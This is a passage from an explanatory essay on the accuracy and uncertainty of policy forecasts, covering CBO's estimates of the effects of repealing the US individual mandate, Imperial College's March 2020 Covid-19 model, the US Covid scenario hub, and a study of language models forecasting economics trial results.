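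Five million of the 13 million were people who would otherwise have been on Medicaid. That is a surprisingly large share, since Medicaid costs its members little or nothing and many of them were exempt from the penalty. According to Masi, CBO's reasons were that some exempt people did not know they were exempt, some applied for marketplace insurance because of the mandate and found that they qualified for Medicaid, and some followed the example of people around them. These reasons are plausible, but it is hard to measure how many people enrolled for each.

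Actuaries at the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid assumed that repeal would not affect Medicaid. The National Taxpayers Union's *New Report Reveals How Wrong CBO Was About the Individual Mandate* quotes their estimate that about 2.5 million fewer people would have private insurance in 2019, with smaller effects after that. CBO's figure for private insurance that year was about 3 million. The two forecasts were therefore close for private insurance in the first year, but they differed on Medicaid and on whether the effect would grow or shrink.

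CBO was already rebuilding its method. A year earlier, it had forecast 16 million more uninsured for 2026 in a similar estimate. Its preliminary work on the new method pointed to an effect smaller than 13 million, but that method was unfinished and Congress was about to decide, so CBO published the old method's result with a warning. In 2018 it cut its forecast to 3 million for 2019 and 8.5 million for 2027, as HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won’t be as bad for insurance coverage* reported. The Fiscal Times' *Federal Subsidies for Insured People Under Age 65 Will Total $737 Billion* (2019) gives a later CBO estimate of 7 million for 2021, down from 12 million.

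Critics pointed to a larger drop in CBO's estimates. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* compared the 3 million with CBO's early 2017 estimate that a health bill would leave 14 million more people uninsured in the first year, mostly because it repealed the mandate. The comparison exaggerates the change, because that bill had other provisions and CBO had to measure it against an older baseline. Still, much of the drop reflects CBO's revised view of how strongly and quickly people would react.

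### After the penalty fell to zero

The penalty ended in January 2019, and survey data differ on what happened to coverage that year. Census Bureau data showed that coverage "held relatively steady", according to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happened to the mandate, the third leg of the stool?* (2020). But *Changes in Coverage and Cost-Related Delays in Care for Latino Individuals*, which uses the National Health Interview Survey, puts the uninsured share of adults at 12.3% in 2016–2018 and 15.0% in 2019. That rise would be about 5 million people among roughly 200 million working-age adults. The survey covered 20,600 adults in 2019, so sampling error was only about half a percentage point either way.

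CBO's figure of 4 million would have seemed far too high to an official who saw only the Census data, and perhaps slightly too low to one who saw only the health survey. The two sources probably disagree partly because their methods differ. The health survey introduced a new questionnaire in 2019, and one of the main Census figures counts only people who were uninsured all year.

Even a perfect survey would not have measured the effect of repeal, because other things changed too. In late 2017 the administration stopped reimbursing insurers for mandatory discounts to poorer customers. Many insurers then raised the premiums that determine subsidies, so subsidies grew and some people could get a basic plan free. The administration also cut advertising for the marketplaces. Axios' *The ACA is doing fine without a mandate penalty* (2020) notes that premiums fell by 2–3% in 2020, after insurers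 had raised them partly because they expected the penalty to end. A comparison of 2018 with 2019 misses that earlier rise.

The gap between the actual and forecast number of uninsured people is the sum of two errors:

gap = (error in forecasting the number with the penalty) + (error in forecasting the effect of repeal).

Nobody can calculate either term from the totals, because nobody observed 2019 with the penalty still in place. That unobserved outcome corresponds to the missing Y(0) in the job-training example, but for a whole country.

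The problem gets worse with time, because other policies change too. CBO (2023) estimated that 24.3 million people were uninsured in 2023, a record low, with the penalty still at zero. The November 2017 forecast was that repeal would leave 12 million more people uninsured that year. In the meantime, Congress had raised marketplace subsidies in 2021, and during the pandemic it had given states extra money on condition that they kept people on Medicaid. The record low is therefore compatible with repeal having added zero, 5 million or 12 million people to the uninsured.

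CBO expected the market to stay stable in almost all areas. Some economists and insurers predicted a "death spiral," in which healthy customers leave, premiums rise and more customers leave until the market collapses. That did not happen, and critics also blamed forecasters, though CBO had not predicted it.

Researchers can better estimate the effect of repeal by comparing people it affected with people it did not. Aparna Soni compared states that had their own mandate in 2019 with states that did not. She found that the likelihood of becoming newly uninsured rose 24% where no mandate remained, according to American University's *Repeal of ACA Mandate Linked to Rise in Uninsurance Levels*. That is a relative increase, so a 5% chance would become 6.2%. The estimate depends on the two groups of states otherwise following similar paths, and Soni left out people poor enough to qualify for Medicaid,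 so her study cannot settle the argument about CBO's 5 million.

Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution had used a different comparison in 2018. In *How Did the ACA's Individual Mandate Affect Insurance Coverage?* he looked at people whose incomes were too high for marketplace subsidies, so the subsidies could not explain their decisions. Healthcare Dive reports his conclusion that about 8 million more people would have been uninsured in 2016 without the mandate. A national estimate like this requires an assumption about how poorer people responded, and forecasters disagreed most about that group. Fiedler returned to the subject in *The ACA's Individual Mandate In Retrospect* (2020).

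Citing Fiedler among others, Hong and Hopkins, who both work at CBO, now class the mandate's nonfinancial effect as "very small", meaning that it changed the share of eligible people who enrol by less than one percentage point. CBO's 2017 forecast relied on nonfinancial effects to amplify the effect of the penalty, so this rating is a reason to think the forecast was too high. But the penalty itself mattered to some people, and the evidence as a whole suggests that repeal did reduce coverage, though by less than CBO forecast in 2017. How much less is still unclear. Nobody will be able to test the forecast for 2027 cleanly either, because Congress changed the rules again in 2025.

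Nonfinancial effects can be large in other policies. CBO estimates that new work requirements for Medicaid will cause about 2.9 million people to lose coverage in 2034 because they neither meet the requirements nor qualify for an exception. It expects another 2.8 million to lose coverage because applying will take more steps, even though they meet the requirements or qualify for an exception. Nearly half of the estimated loss therefore depends on CBO's judgement about how paperwork affects enrollment.

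### Errors that cancel out

CBO's earlier forecasts show how a fairly accurate forecast of the total number of uninsured people can hide a large error in the forecast of marketplace enrollment. In March 2010, CBO expected about 21 million people to have marketplace insurance in 2016 and about 22 million to be uninsured. About 10 million had marketplace insurance that year, 11 million fewer than forecast, and about 27 million were uninsured, 5 million more than forecast.

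The forecast of the total was more accurate mainly because many of the people CBO had expected to buy marketplace plans had insurance from somewhere else. Fewer employers dropped their health plans than CBO had expected, and some people bought policies directly from insurers. Part of the error in the total came from a 2012 Supreme Court decision rather than from the modelling. The decision allowed states to refuse the law's expansion of Medicaid, and many did. Whether a worker gets insurance from an employer or a marketplace matters a great deal to a budget official, because the government subsidises the two in different ways, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how many people are uninsured.

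The 2018 revision contains a similar offset. CBO's *Federal subsidies for health insurance coverage for people under age 65* (2018) forecast 5 million more uninsured people in 2027 than CBO had forecast the previous September. Repeal alone added 8.5 million, so CBO's other changes must have subtracted about 3.5 million. Someone who checked only the total in 2027 could find it exactly right even if the estimates for repeal and for the other changes were both wrong.

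CBO's record on existing law is better. The 2019 edition of CBO's *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance Coverage for People Under Age 65* compares actual spending in 2018 with the agency's September 2017 projections. The largest error was a 5% overestimate for Medicaid. However, the penalty was still in force in 2018, so the comparison tests CBO's short-term projections and provides little evidence about its estimates of the effects of repeal.

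### One number or a range

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for the practice of giving Congress exact figures that the data and assumptions can't support. One of his examples is CBO's estimate in March 2010 that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The figure depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to a new system, but CBO gave no range. Manski thinks Washington treats such numbers as facts by convention. He wants CBO to publish lower and upper bounds, and he has worked out decision rules for officials who have only a range.

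The charge partly fits the 2017 forecast. CBO called its estimates "inherently imprecise" and explained what could make the effect larger or smaller, but it did not quantify that uncertainty. Masi writes that CBO's reviewers make sure a published estimate is in the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes. But CBO's preliminary results, which it did not mention until the fourth page, already pointed to a smaller effect, so 13 million was probably above the middle of what its own analysts expected.

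CBO's defenders can answer that budget rules require a single number. Republicans were passing the tax bill under a special procedure that allowed the bill to add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Senate could not have determined from a range of $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion whether the bill complied. The expected $338 billion saving from repeal made room for larger tax cuts under that limit. If the saving was a third smaller than forecast, as the loss of coverage was, it was about $225 billion, and the difference would be added to the deficit.

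That is a good argument for having an official number, but it does not explain why the number must appear alone. The United Kingdom's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes ratings of how uncertain its estimates are, and CBO had studied those ratings, according to its *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* (2018). Workload is a fairer objection. CBO must by law estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and in 2017 it produced 740 formal estimates with about 235 employees. It could not do a full uncertainty analysis for each, but it could give every estimate a simple rating and provide ranges only for the few bills where a guess about behaviour changes the estimate by hundreds of billions of dollars.

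Neutrality is a better reason for caution. Congress chooses CBO's director without regard to party, and CBO makes no policy recommendations. In the debate over repeal, the administration and Republicans in Congress argued that the mandate had little or no effect on coverage. If CBO had published a range of 3 million to 13 million, each side could have quoted the end it preferred. A single number at least gives opponents the same starting point. But it did not protect CBO from political attack, and a range that included CBO's later estimates would have been easier to defend.

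CBO also opens its methods to criticism, which lets outsiders find weak assumptions. CBO (2018), a letter to the Senate Budget Committee's chairman, described a review panel for the new model that included people recommended by the committee's staff. CBO promised to publish key equations and parts of the computer code, and to check the model against coverage data from 2015 to 2018. The review and the code are valuable, but the data check is weaker, for a reason close to the Lucas critique. A penalty applied in all four years, and CBO adjusts the model's constants to match enrolment, so a close fit could not show what people would do without a penalty. A committee deciding how far to trust such an estimate could ask CBO to rerun the model with a weaker and a stronger behavioural response, as the RAND researchers did, and to publish those results beside the official one.

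## Imperial College's epidemic model in March 2020

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published estimates of how many people Covid-19 would kill under different government responses. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there was no response at all. A week later the UK was in lockdown. Some people mistakenly cite the 510,000 as the number of deaths that lockdown prevented, and others wrongly call it a failed prediction.

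The team used an agent-based model, in which simulated people infect one another.

### Households, schools and contact rates

The model was originally built to plan for pandemic influenza. It spreads simulated people across a map according to population density and groups them into households that match the census. It assigns children to schools and workers to workplaces at realistic commuting distances. People can catch the virus at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, and each setting accounts for about a third of infections.

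Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each early case infects 2.4 others (the basic reproduction number, or R0), with an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. They estimated that 0.9% of infected people die, ranging from 0.002% of children under 10 to 9.3% of people aged 80 or over.

A policy enters the simulation as a change in how often people meet:

| Policy | Assumed change in contacts | Assumed compliance |
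|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days | Outside the home −75% | 70% |
| The rest of their household stays at home for 14 days | In the community −75%, within the household +100% | 50% |
| People over 70 keep their distance | At work −50%, within the household +25%, elsewhere −75% | 75% |
| Everyone keeps their distance | At work −25%, within the household +25%, in the community −75% | Everyone |
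| All schools and most universities close | Within students' households +50%, in the community +25% | Everyone |

Ferguson and colleagues called these assumptions plausible and mostly pessimistic. The assumptions are largely judgements about behaviour, like CBO's dollar figure for how people respond to a mandate.

Simple arithmetic gives a death toll close to the headline figure, with little need for the simulation. If everybody mixed at random, the share of people eventually infected, z, would satisfy z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z), which gives 88% when R0 is 2.4. The simulation gave 81%, partly because people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so if 81% are infected and 0.9% of those die, there would be about 474,000 deaths.

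The projected death total is also less precise than it looks. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases it from 410,000 to 550,000. The fatality rate matters more, since its 95% interval ran from 0.4% to 1.4%, which by simple proportion implies between about 230,000 and 790,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues reported this interval but gave deaths as a single number. But they found that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed across a range of fatality rates, so the comparison between policies was more reliable than the totals.

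### Hospital beds and the change of strategy

The report compared two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic but lets it run its course, while suppression brings the number of people each case infects below one, so that the epidemic shrinks. These are the main results for Great Britain with R0 at 2.4. The ranges reflect different rules for when distancing starts.

| Response | Deaths | Peak need for intensive care, relative to about 5,000 beds |
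|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | More than 30 times |
| Mitigation: isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s, for about three months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times |
| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone, on and off for two years | 85,000–98,000 | About twice |
| The same, plus school and university closures | 8,700–39,000 | Within capacity |

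Under the last option, distancing would have been in force for roughly three quarters of the two years.

In early March the UK was following a mitigation strategy. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) describes a leaked paper of 9 March in which Steven Riley, also at Imperial, warned the government to abandon that strategy. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had ruled out mitigation only in the previous few days, because of hospital capacity. Estimated demand for intensive care had doubled in light of data from Italy and the UK, and the health service had become more certain about how many beds it could add.

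The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) considered the report on the day it appeared. The government's page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), lists it as one of four papers behind a consensus among modelling groups. Ferguson told the UK's public inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that he had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic. His team's numbers therefore reached ministers through advisers and officials, alongside other groups' work and the news that many countries had already imposed similar measures. The report probably hastened the change of strategy, but nobody can say by how much.

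*Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) points out that the Imperial team had not modelled the lockdown that followed. Rice, Wynne and colleagues re-ran the model to explain an odd result in the team's report. The best mitigation package cut deaths by about half, but with school and university closures added, it cut them by only about 30%. In the simulation, closures keep many young people from catching the virus while the measures last. Those people are still susceptible afterwards, so a later wave spreads among them and reaches older people who have stopped keeping their distance.

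That result depends on the measures ending on schedule and no vaccine arriving, but the UK began vaccinating in December 2020. Even so, *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, which uses data from 2020 to 2022, gives a median estimate of a 7% increase in UK deaths from closures. This estimate is mild support at best, because it also comes from a simulated counterfactual.

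### A forecast that changes its own outcome

By the end of 2023 the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). The model's projection of 510,000 deaths was about twice as high, but it assumed that neither the government nor the public would react, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. In fact, the UK had lockdowns, people became more cautious, and vaccines eventually arrived. The difference between the two totals combines the effects of these changes with any error in the model.

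The lower toll does not confirm the figure either, because the death records would be the same whether 250,000 or 800,000 people would have died without any response.

A published forecast can also affect the event it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this performativity. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers may choose that road and fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect. As long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

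Suppose a more alarming forecast makes people more careful, so that deaths equal 510,000 − 0.7 × the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 510,000, 153,000 people die. If she publishes 300,000, 300,000 people die, so her forecast is exactly right but there are 147,000 more deaths. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts of this kind are always achievable and shows that they are often undesirable. A government that judged forecasters only by whether their published numbers came true would reward the forecast that led to more deaths.

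The forecast of 510,000 deaths if nobody reacts is conditional, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how people respond to it. But any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the warning worked, whether or not it did, so officials need other evidence about what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

Rice and colleagues reran the model with measures close to those the UK adopted and found that it reproduced actual deaths well if R0 was between 3.0 and 3.5 and the epidemic had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. Ackland, who worked on that study, wrote in *Covid-19* (2020) that the Imperial model "has proved remarkably accurate". This is generous, because the good fit depends on inputs that nobody had in early March. How far off the original inputs were is also disputed. A witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) estimates that the epidemic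 was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which it places within the range that Report 9 explored.

A model can match deaths under lockdown and still be badly wrong about an epidemic without one. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) showed that quite different assumptions can all produce realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions while implying very different numbers of immune people. The fitted Phillips curve had a similar weakness, despite matching 20 years of data.

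### Sweden without a lockdown

Sweden offers a partial check because it did not order a general lockdown in the spring of 2020. It banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved older students to remote teaching, but otherwise relied mostly on advice.

Ferguson and colleagues thought their results applied to most high-income countries. Scaled to Sweden's 10 million people, the results imply about 80,000 deaths with no response and 40,000 with the best mitigation package. Projections made for Sweden were similar. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* reviews one model that predicted about 40,000 deaths with social distancing alone and 5,000 to 8,000 with stricter isolation. By 1 September Sweden had recorded about 5,800 deaths. The model had fitted deaths up to 20 April well, but the review calls its predictions of total deaths and intensive care demand "way off the mark".

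*COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* gives a more favourable picture. It used a model that divides people into groups such as susceptible and infectious, and its scenarios ranged from 5,000 to 41,000 deaths by 1 September. The scenario with moderate to strong distancing matched the data to the end of May, which shows the model could describe what happened. But an official in March needed to know which scenario Swedes would choose, and she could not learn that from an eightfold range of deaths.

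The most likely explanation for the low toll is that people cut their contacts by much more than the modellers assumed they would without orders. In the random-mixing equation above, a lasting 30% cut in contacts lowers R0 from 2.4 to 1.68 and the share of people infected from 88% to 68%. A 50% cut lowers the share to 31%. Misjudging voluntary behaviour can therefore greatly change the predicted death toll, and it can also shift the predicted timing of the epidemic. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) found that adding a small behavioural response to a standard model delayed its peak by up to 50%.

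Ferguson and colleagues warned that people would very probably change their behaviour without being ordered to, but left this out of their no-response scenario. The scenario held contact rates fixed as deaths rose, which leaves it open to the Lucas critique. In one attempt to fill this gap, Chopra and colleagues simulated New Yorkers and used a language model to determine their willingness to leave home.

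The useful baseline for a decision about lockdown was what would happen if the government issued no orders but people changed their behaviour out of fear. Subtracting actual deaths from the projected 510,000 credits the government with the effect of precautions people would have taken anyway. Sweden's experience suggests that this effect was large, but its size in Britain can't be calculated from Swedish data because the two countries differ in household size, density and much else. Sweden's September death count was also not final, because another deadly wave followed that winter.

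The same uncertainty affects the UK inquiry's best-known number. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that a prompter response could have saved more than 20,000 lives. The precise figure, 23,000 fewer deaths if lockdown had come a week earlier, comes from modelling by Ferguson's team. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's objection that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that the figure is an estimate, but there is good reason to expect that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives. If infections double every four days, starting a week earlier leaves about 30% as many people infected when the measures begin. Fewer lives would have been saved if voluntary caution had already slowed the epidemic before 23 March, and the dispute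 is about how much it had.

### Three inputs out of 940

Critics also attacked the software. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) argues that anyone reusing an influenza model for a new virus should justify each inherited assumption, and quotes Ferguson's admission that the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". The team later released a rebuilt version called CovidSim, and Rice and colleagues reproduced the report's main results with it. Those results therefore do not seem to have come from flaws in the original code, but its poor state did stop outsiders from checking them in March, when checking would have been most useful.

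The assumptions were a bigger source of uncertainty. Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań tested this in 2021. They varied 60 of CovidSim's 940 input parameters, many of which are unused for Covid-19, in exploratory runs. They kept the 19 that affected the results most and gave each a plausible range. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, choosing the combinations of inputs systematically and testing the most influential inputs in more detail.

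Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The last two concern behaviour or policy, so an official could have learned a good deal about the model by asking only about them.

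The researchers measured spread as the standard deviation divided by the average. This ratio averaged about 0.2 for the inputs. For deaths, it was 0.61 in the scenario with stricter control and 0.39 in the other, so the model roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first scenario and doubled it in the second. Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The researchers' average prediction was almost double that figure, with a small chance of deaths reaching five or six times it.

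This amplification is mostly a property of epidemics, so a simpler model would have the same problem. Ten rounds of infection multiply the number of new cases by 2.6 if each case infects 1.1 others, and by 6.2 if each infects 1.2. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that extra detail adds uncertainty and little of use for setting policy. That is fair for the estimate of 510,000 deaths, which one line of arithmetic nearly reproduces, but less fair for a choice between closing schools and quarantining households, which requires a model that includes both.

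Even these wide ranges did not include the UK's actual death toll in either scenario, mainly because the simulated epidemics started too slowly. The researchers had varied other inputs but kept each scenario's settings fixed, including R0 and the rules for starting and stopping measures. A range that covers only some of the uncertainty can make officials too confident in a forecast.

### Wrong scenarios and wrong models

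The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub allows a better test, because its organisers recorded the assumptions behind each projection and later compared them with events. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 public rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths up to a year ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, combining two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spreads.

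A projection can be wrong because it assumed the wrong scenario or because the model itself was inaccurate. Suppose a team projects 900 deaths a week, assuming that 80% of people get vaccinated, but only 70% do and 1,500 people die each week. If the team reruns its model with 70% and gets 1,300, the wrong vaccination assumption explains 400 of the 600 weekly deaths that the projection missed, and errors in the model explain the other 200.

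Howerton and colleagues suggest such reruns for future work. In their evaluation, they picked out the periods when a scenario had stayed close to reality. They discarded all weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant, on average 22 weeks into a projection, and then kept the scenarios nearest to actual vaccination rates and variant characteristics. This left only 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

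The two kinds of error occurred separately. Omicron's arrival made one round's assumptions obsolete before the hub could publish the projections. In another round, the assumptions about vaccination and how easily the Delta variant spreads held up, but the projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than the teams had assumed and that people had become less cautious during a quiet early summer.

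Individual teams were badly overconfident. Their 95% intervals for weekly deaths contained the result a median of 42% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, the actual errors were about 3.5 times as large as the intervals implied. The hub's combined projection did much better. Its 95% intervals contained the result 78% of the time for deaths, 79% for cases and 80% for hospitalisations. An official relying on those intervals would still have seen results fall outside them about four times as often as the expected 5%, though Howerton and colleagues describe the coverage as near the target.

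The hub combined the teams' projections by averaging their probabilities, after removing the most extreme values. If one team expects 1,000 to 2,000 deaths and another expects 4,000 to 5,000, this method gives weight to both possibilities, whereas averaging the ends of their ranges would give 2,500 to 3,500, which neither team believes. The combined projection ranked among the top three on 39 of 42 comparisons and came first more often than any single team. On a score that penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges, it beat a forecast of no change by 58% for deaths and 46% for cases.

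Hospitals most need to know when cases, hospitalisations or deaths will rise, but when these were rising, the combined projection showed a rise only 24% of the time. The projection was also sometimes accurate by luck. If scenario error and model error had been cleanly separated, the scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections, but they did so in only 57% of comparisons.

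Howerton and colleagues had no data to check the hub's assumptions about measures such as distancing. They also did not try to score the projected difference between scenarios with and without an intervention, although such projections directly informed the US decision in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. The projected difference can be more accurate than either scenario's total, because an error that adds the same number of deaths to both scenarios cancels out. But an error in how well the booster works remains, and if few people have had the booster, even perfectly accurate projections of weekly deaths would barely test for it.

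## Language models forecasting the results of trials

A randomised trial measures the effect of an intervention, which the evaluators of the US epidemic projections did not try to score. Economists often describe a trial in a public registry before they know its result. Researchers can therefore give a language model the description, ask it to predict the effect and compare its prediction with the result published later.

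In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested how well six models from OpenAI and Anthropic forecast the results of trials. Of the existing tests, this one comes closest to showing whether language models can forecast the effects of policies and how far officials can trust the models' stated uncertainty.

### From a study plan to a scored forecast

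Vivalt searched two registries for studies whose results first became public in 2026 and found 39 suitable papers. In a registration, researchers state what they will do, to whom, and which outcomes they will measure. Some add a detailed analysis plan.

One language model turned these documents into questions and another checked them, both without seeing the results. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The six models received the study description and the questions, with no web access or other tools. For each question, they gave an average forecast and several quantiles, which are values that the result has a stated chance of falling below. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is an 80% interval.

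The models wrote 14,103 questions, but the papers contained a matching result for only 5,307. Vivalt dropped results that she could not convert to standard deviations or that answered a noticeably different question, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The reviewers who judged the matches could not see the forecasts.

Each model forecast only results released after its knowledge cutoff, because older results may be in its training data. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so its score comes from 862 questions in 21 papers released from May onwards. Some findings could still have appeared earlier in a seminar abstract or press interview. Vivalt excluded papers where she found such disclosures and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the 39 papers she kept but flagged some in the papers she excluded.

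### Errors on 862 questions

Vivalt calculated the mean squared error by averaging the squared errors within each paper and then across papers. The table shows it for the 21 most recent papers, along with its square root, which is easier to interpret because it is in standard deviations.

| Forecaster | Knowledge cutoff | Mean squared error | Square root, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 | 0.17 |
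| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 | 0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 | 0.20 |

GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted no effect, and 39% lower than if it had predicted the average effect in the other papers, even though that average uses results nobody had when the forecasts were made. Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Fable 5, although Opus's training data ended about five months earlier. This is some evidence that the later models' accuracy did not come from trial results leaking into their training data.

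Half of GPT-6 Astra's errors were smaller than 0.053 SD. In the city with the job-training proposal, where earnings have an SD of $15,000, that is about $800 a year. For a yes-or-no outcome, the SD is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of people with the outcome. So 0.053 SD is 2.7 percentage points if half of the trainees would find work without the training, and 1.6 points if a tenth would.

The $800 figure can give an official too much confidence, because some errors were much larger. The average error was 0.098 SD, or about $1,500, and the root-mean-square error was 0.146 SD, or about $2,200.

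The median error of 0.053 SD is not comparable with the 0.20 in the table's last row, which is the typical size of the effects in these papers. The median ignores the size of the largest misses, whereas the largest effects dominate the 0.20, so comparing the two misleadingly suggests that the error is only about a quarter of the effect. GPT-6 Astra's median error was roughly a third lower than the 0.082 SD from using the other papers' average. Its root-mean-square error was 0.146 SD, about a quarter lower than the 0.200 from always predicting zero. These improvements are useful, but the forecasts won't distinguish a policy that has an effect of 0.05 SD from one that has no effect.

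Part of the measured forecast error comes from chance variation in the trials. Vivalt corrected for this by subtracting the square of the trial's standard error from each squared forecast error. Suppose a model forecasts an effect of 0.10 SD, the paper reports 0.20 SD and the standard error is 0.08 SD. The correction reduces the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0036, which is equivalent to a miss of 0.06 SD instead of 0.10 SD. The corrected error for a single question means little, but the average over many questions estimates how far forecasts are from the true effects.

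For the 538 questions with a usable standard error, the correction reduces GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015. By this corrected measure, the model's forecasts were typically about 0.12 SD from the true effect, while the trials' sampling error was typically about 0.095 SD. The trials were more accurate, but probably by less than most economists would guess. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because many of the questions concern subgroups or secondary outcomes, which trials measure less precisely than their main result.

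Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies that only modestly change the forecast a model could have made. One answer is that economists need those studies to check the forecasts.

### Can officials believe the intervals?

For five of the six models, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported results. For GPT-5.1, the model with the oldest training data, they contained 65.3%. If errors follow a bell curve, GPT-5.1's errors were about a third larger than its intervals implied, and those of the model at 74.7% were about 12% larger. Both models' intervals were far more reliable than those of the individual epidemic teams, whose 95% intervals for deaths typically contained the result less than half the time.

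However, each of these percentages is based on only 21 to 36 papers, and a model's forecasts for questions from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, 21 papers would give the coverage figure a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a model whose true coverage was 70% could easily appear well calibrated. Vivalt's test rules out 80% coverage only for GPT-5.1, but this doesn't show that the other five models achieve it.

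The intervals also describe the result a trial will report, while an official wants to know the true effect. Suppose a planned trial will split 400 people into two equal groups. Chance gives its result a standard error of about 0.10 SD. If a model's 80% interval for the reported result runs from 0 to 0.30 SD, the matching interval for the true effect is roughly 0.07 to 0.23 SD. But good coverage of reported results doesn't guarantee that this narrower interval is right, because in small trials most of the spread comes from chance, which a model can calculate from the sample size without any information about the policy.

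Vivalt's finding about interval width is probably more useful to a government. She sorted the questions into five groups by interval width, and the groups with wider intervals generally had larger errors. A ministry with 20 proposals and money for three trials could therefore first test proposals whose intervals are wide and include both worthwhile and worthless effects. It should ask about trials of the same size for every proposal, since otherwise a wide interval may only mean that the planned trial is small.

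She also fitted a line predicting reported effects from forecast effects. For the 21 most recent papers, its slope was 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Fable 5. A slope of 0.86 means that when one forecast is 0.10 SD higher than another, its reported effect is 0.086 SD higher on average. The forecasts are slightly too spread out, so an official could reasonably shrink a large one by about a tenth.

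That slope deserves less trust than the mean squared error, because it gives every question equal weight, whereas the mean squared error gives every paper equal weight. Two papers supplied 594 of the 862 questions: an experiment with newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and an audit of how nursing homes respond to people of different races. Both papers' plans included pilot findings. The nursing-home plan gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points, which would help anyone forecast the full study. Without the papers whose plans included pilot findings, the mean squared error was 0.023 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.044 for always predicting zero.

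### People forecasting trials

When no trial exists, officials usually rely on somebody's judgement, so the accuracy of human forecasts matters too. Researchers can use the Social Science Prediction Platform to ask people to predict a study's findings. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 forecasts from the platform's first 100 projects, with results available for 66 projects. People overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect.

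DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics forecast slightly better than other people, but that expertise in the study's own field did not help. A minister who consults the leading expert on job training may therefore get a forecast no better than one from a good economist in another field. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate, whereas the language models' narrower intervals went with smaller errors. People's confidence and the width of a model's intervals are different measures, but an official can make some use of a model's stated uncertainty and should be wary of an expert's.

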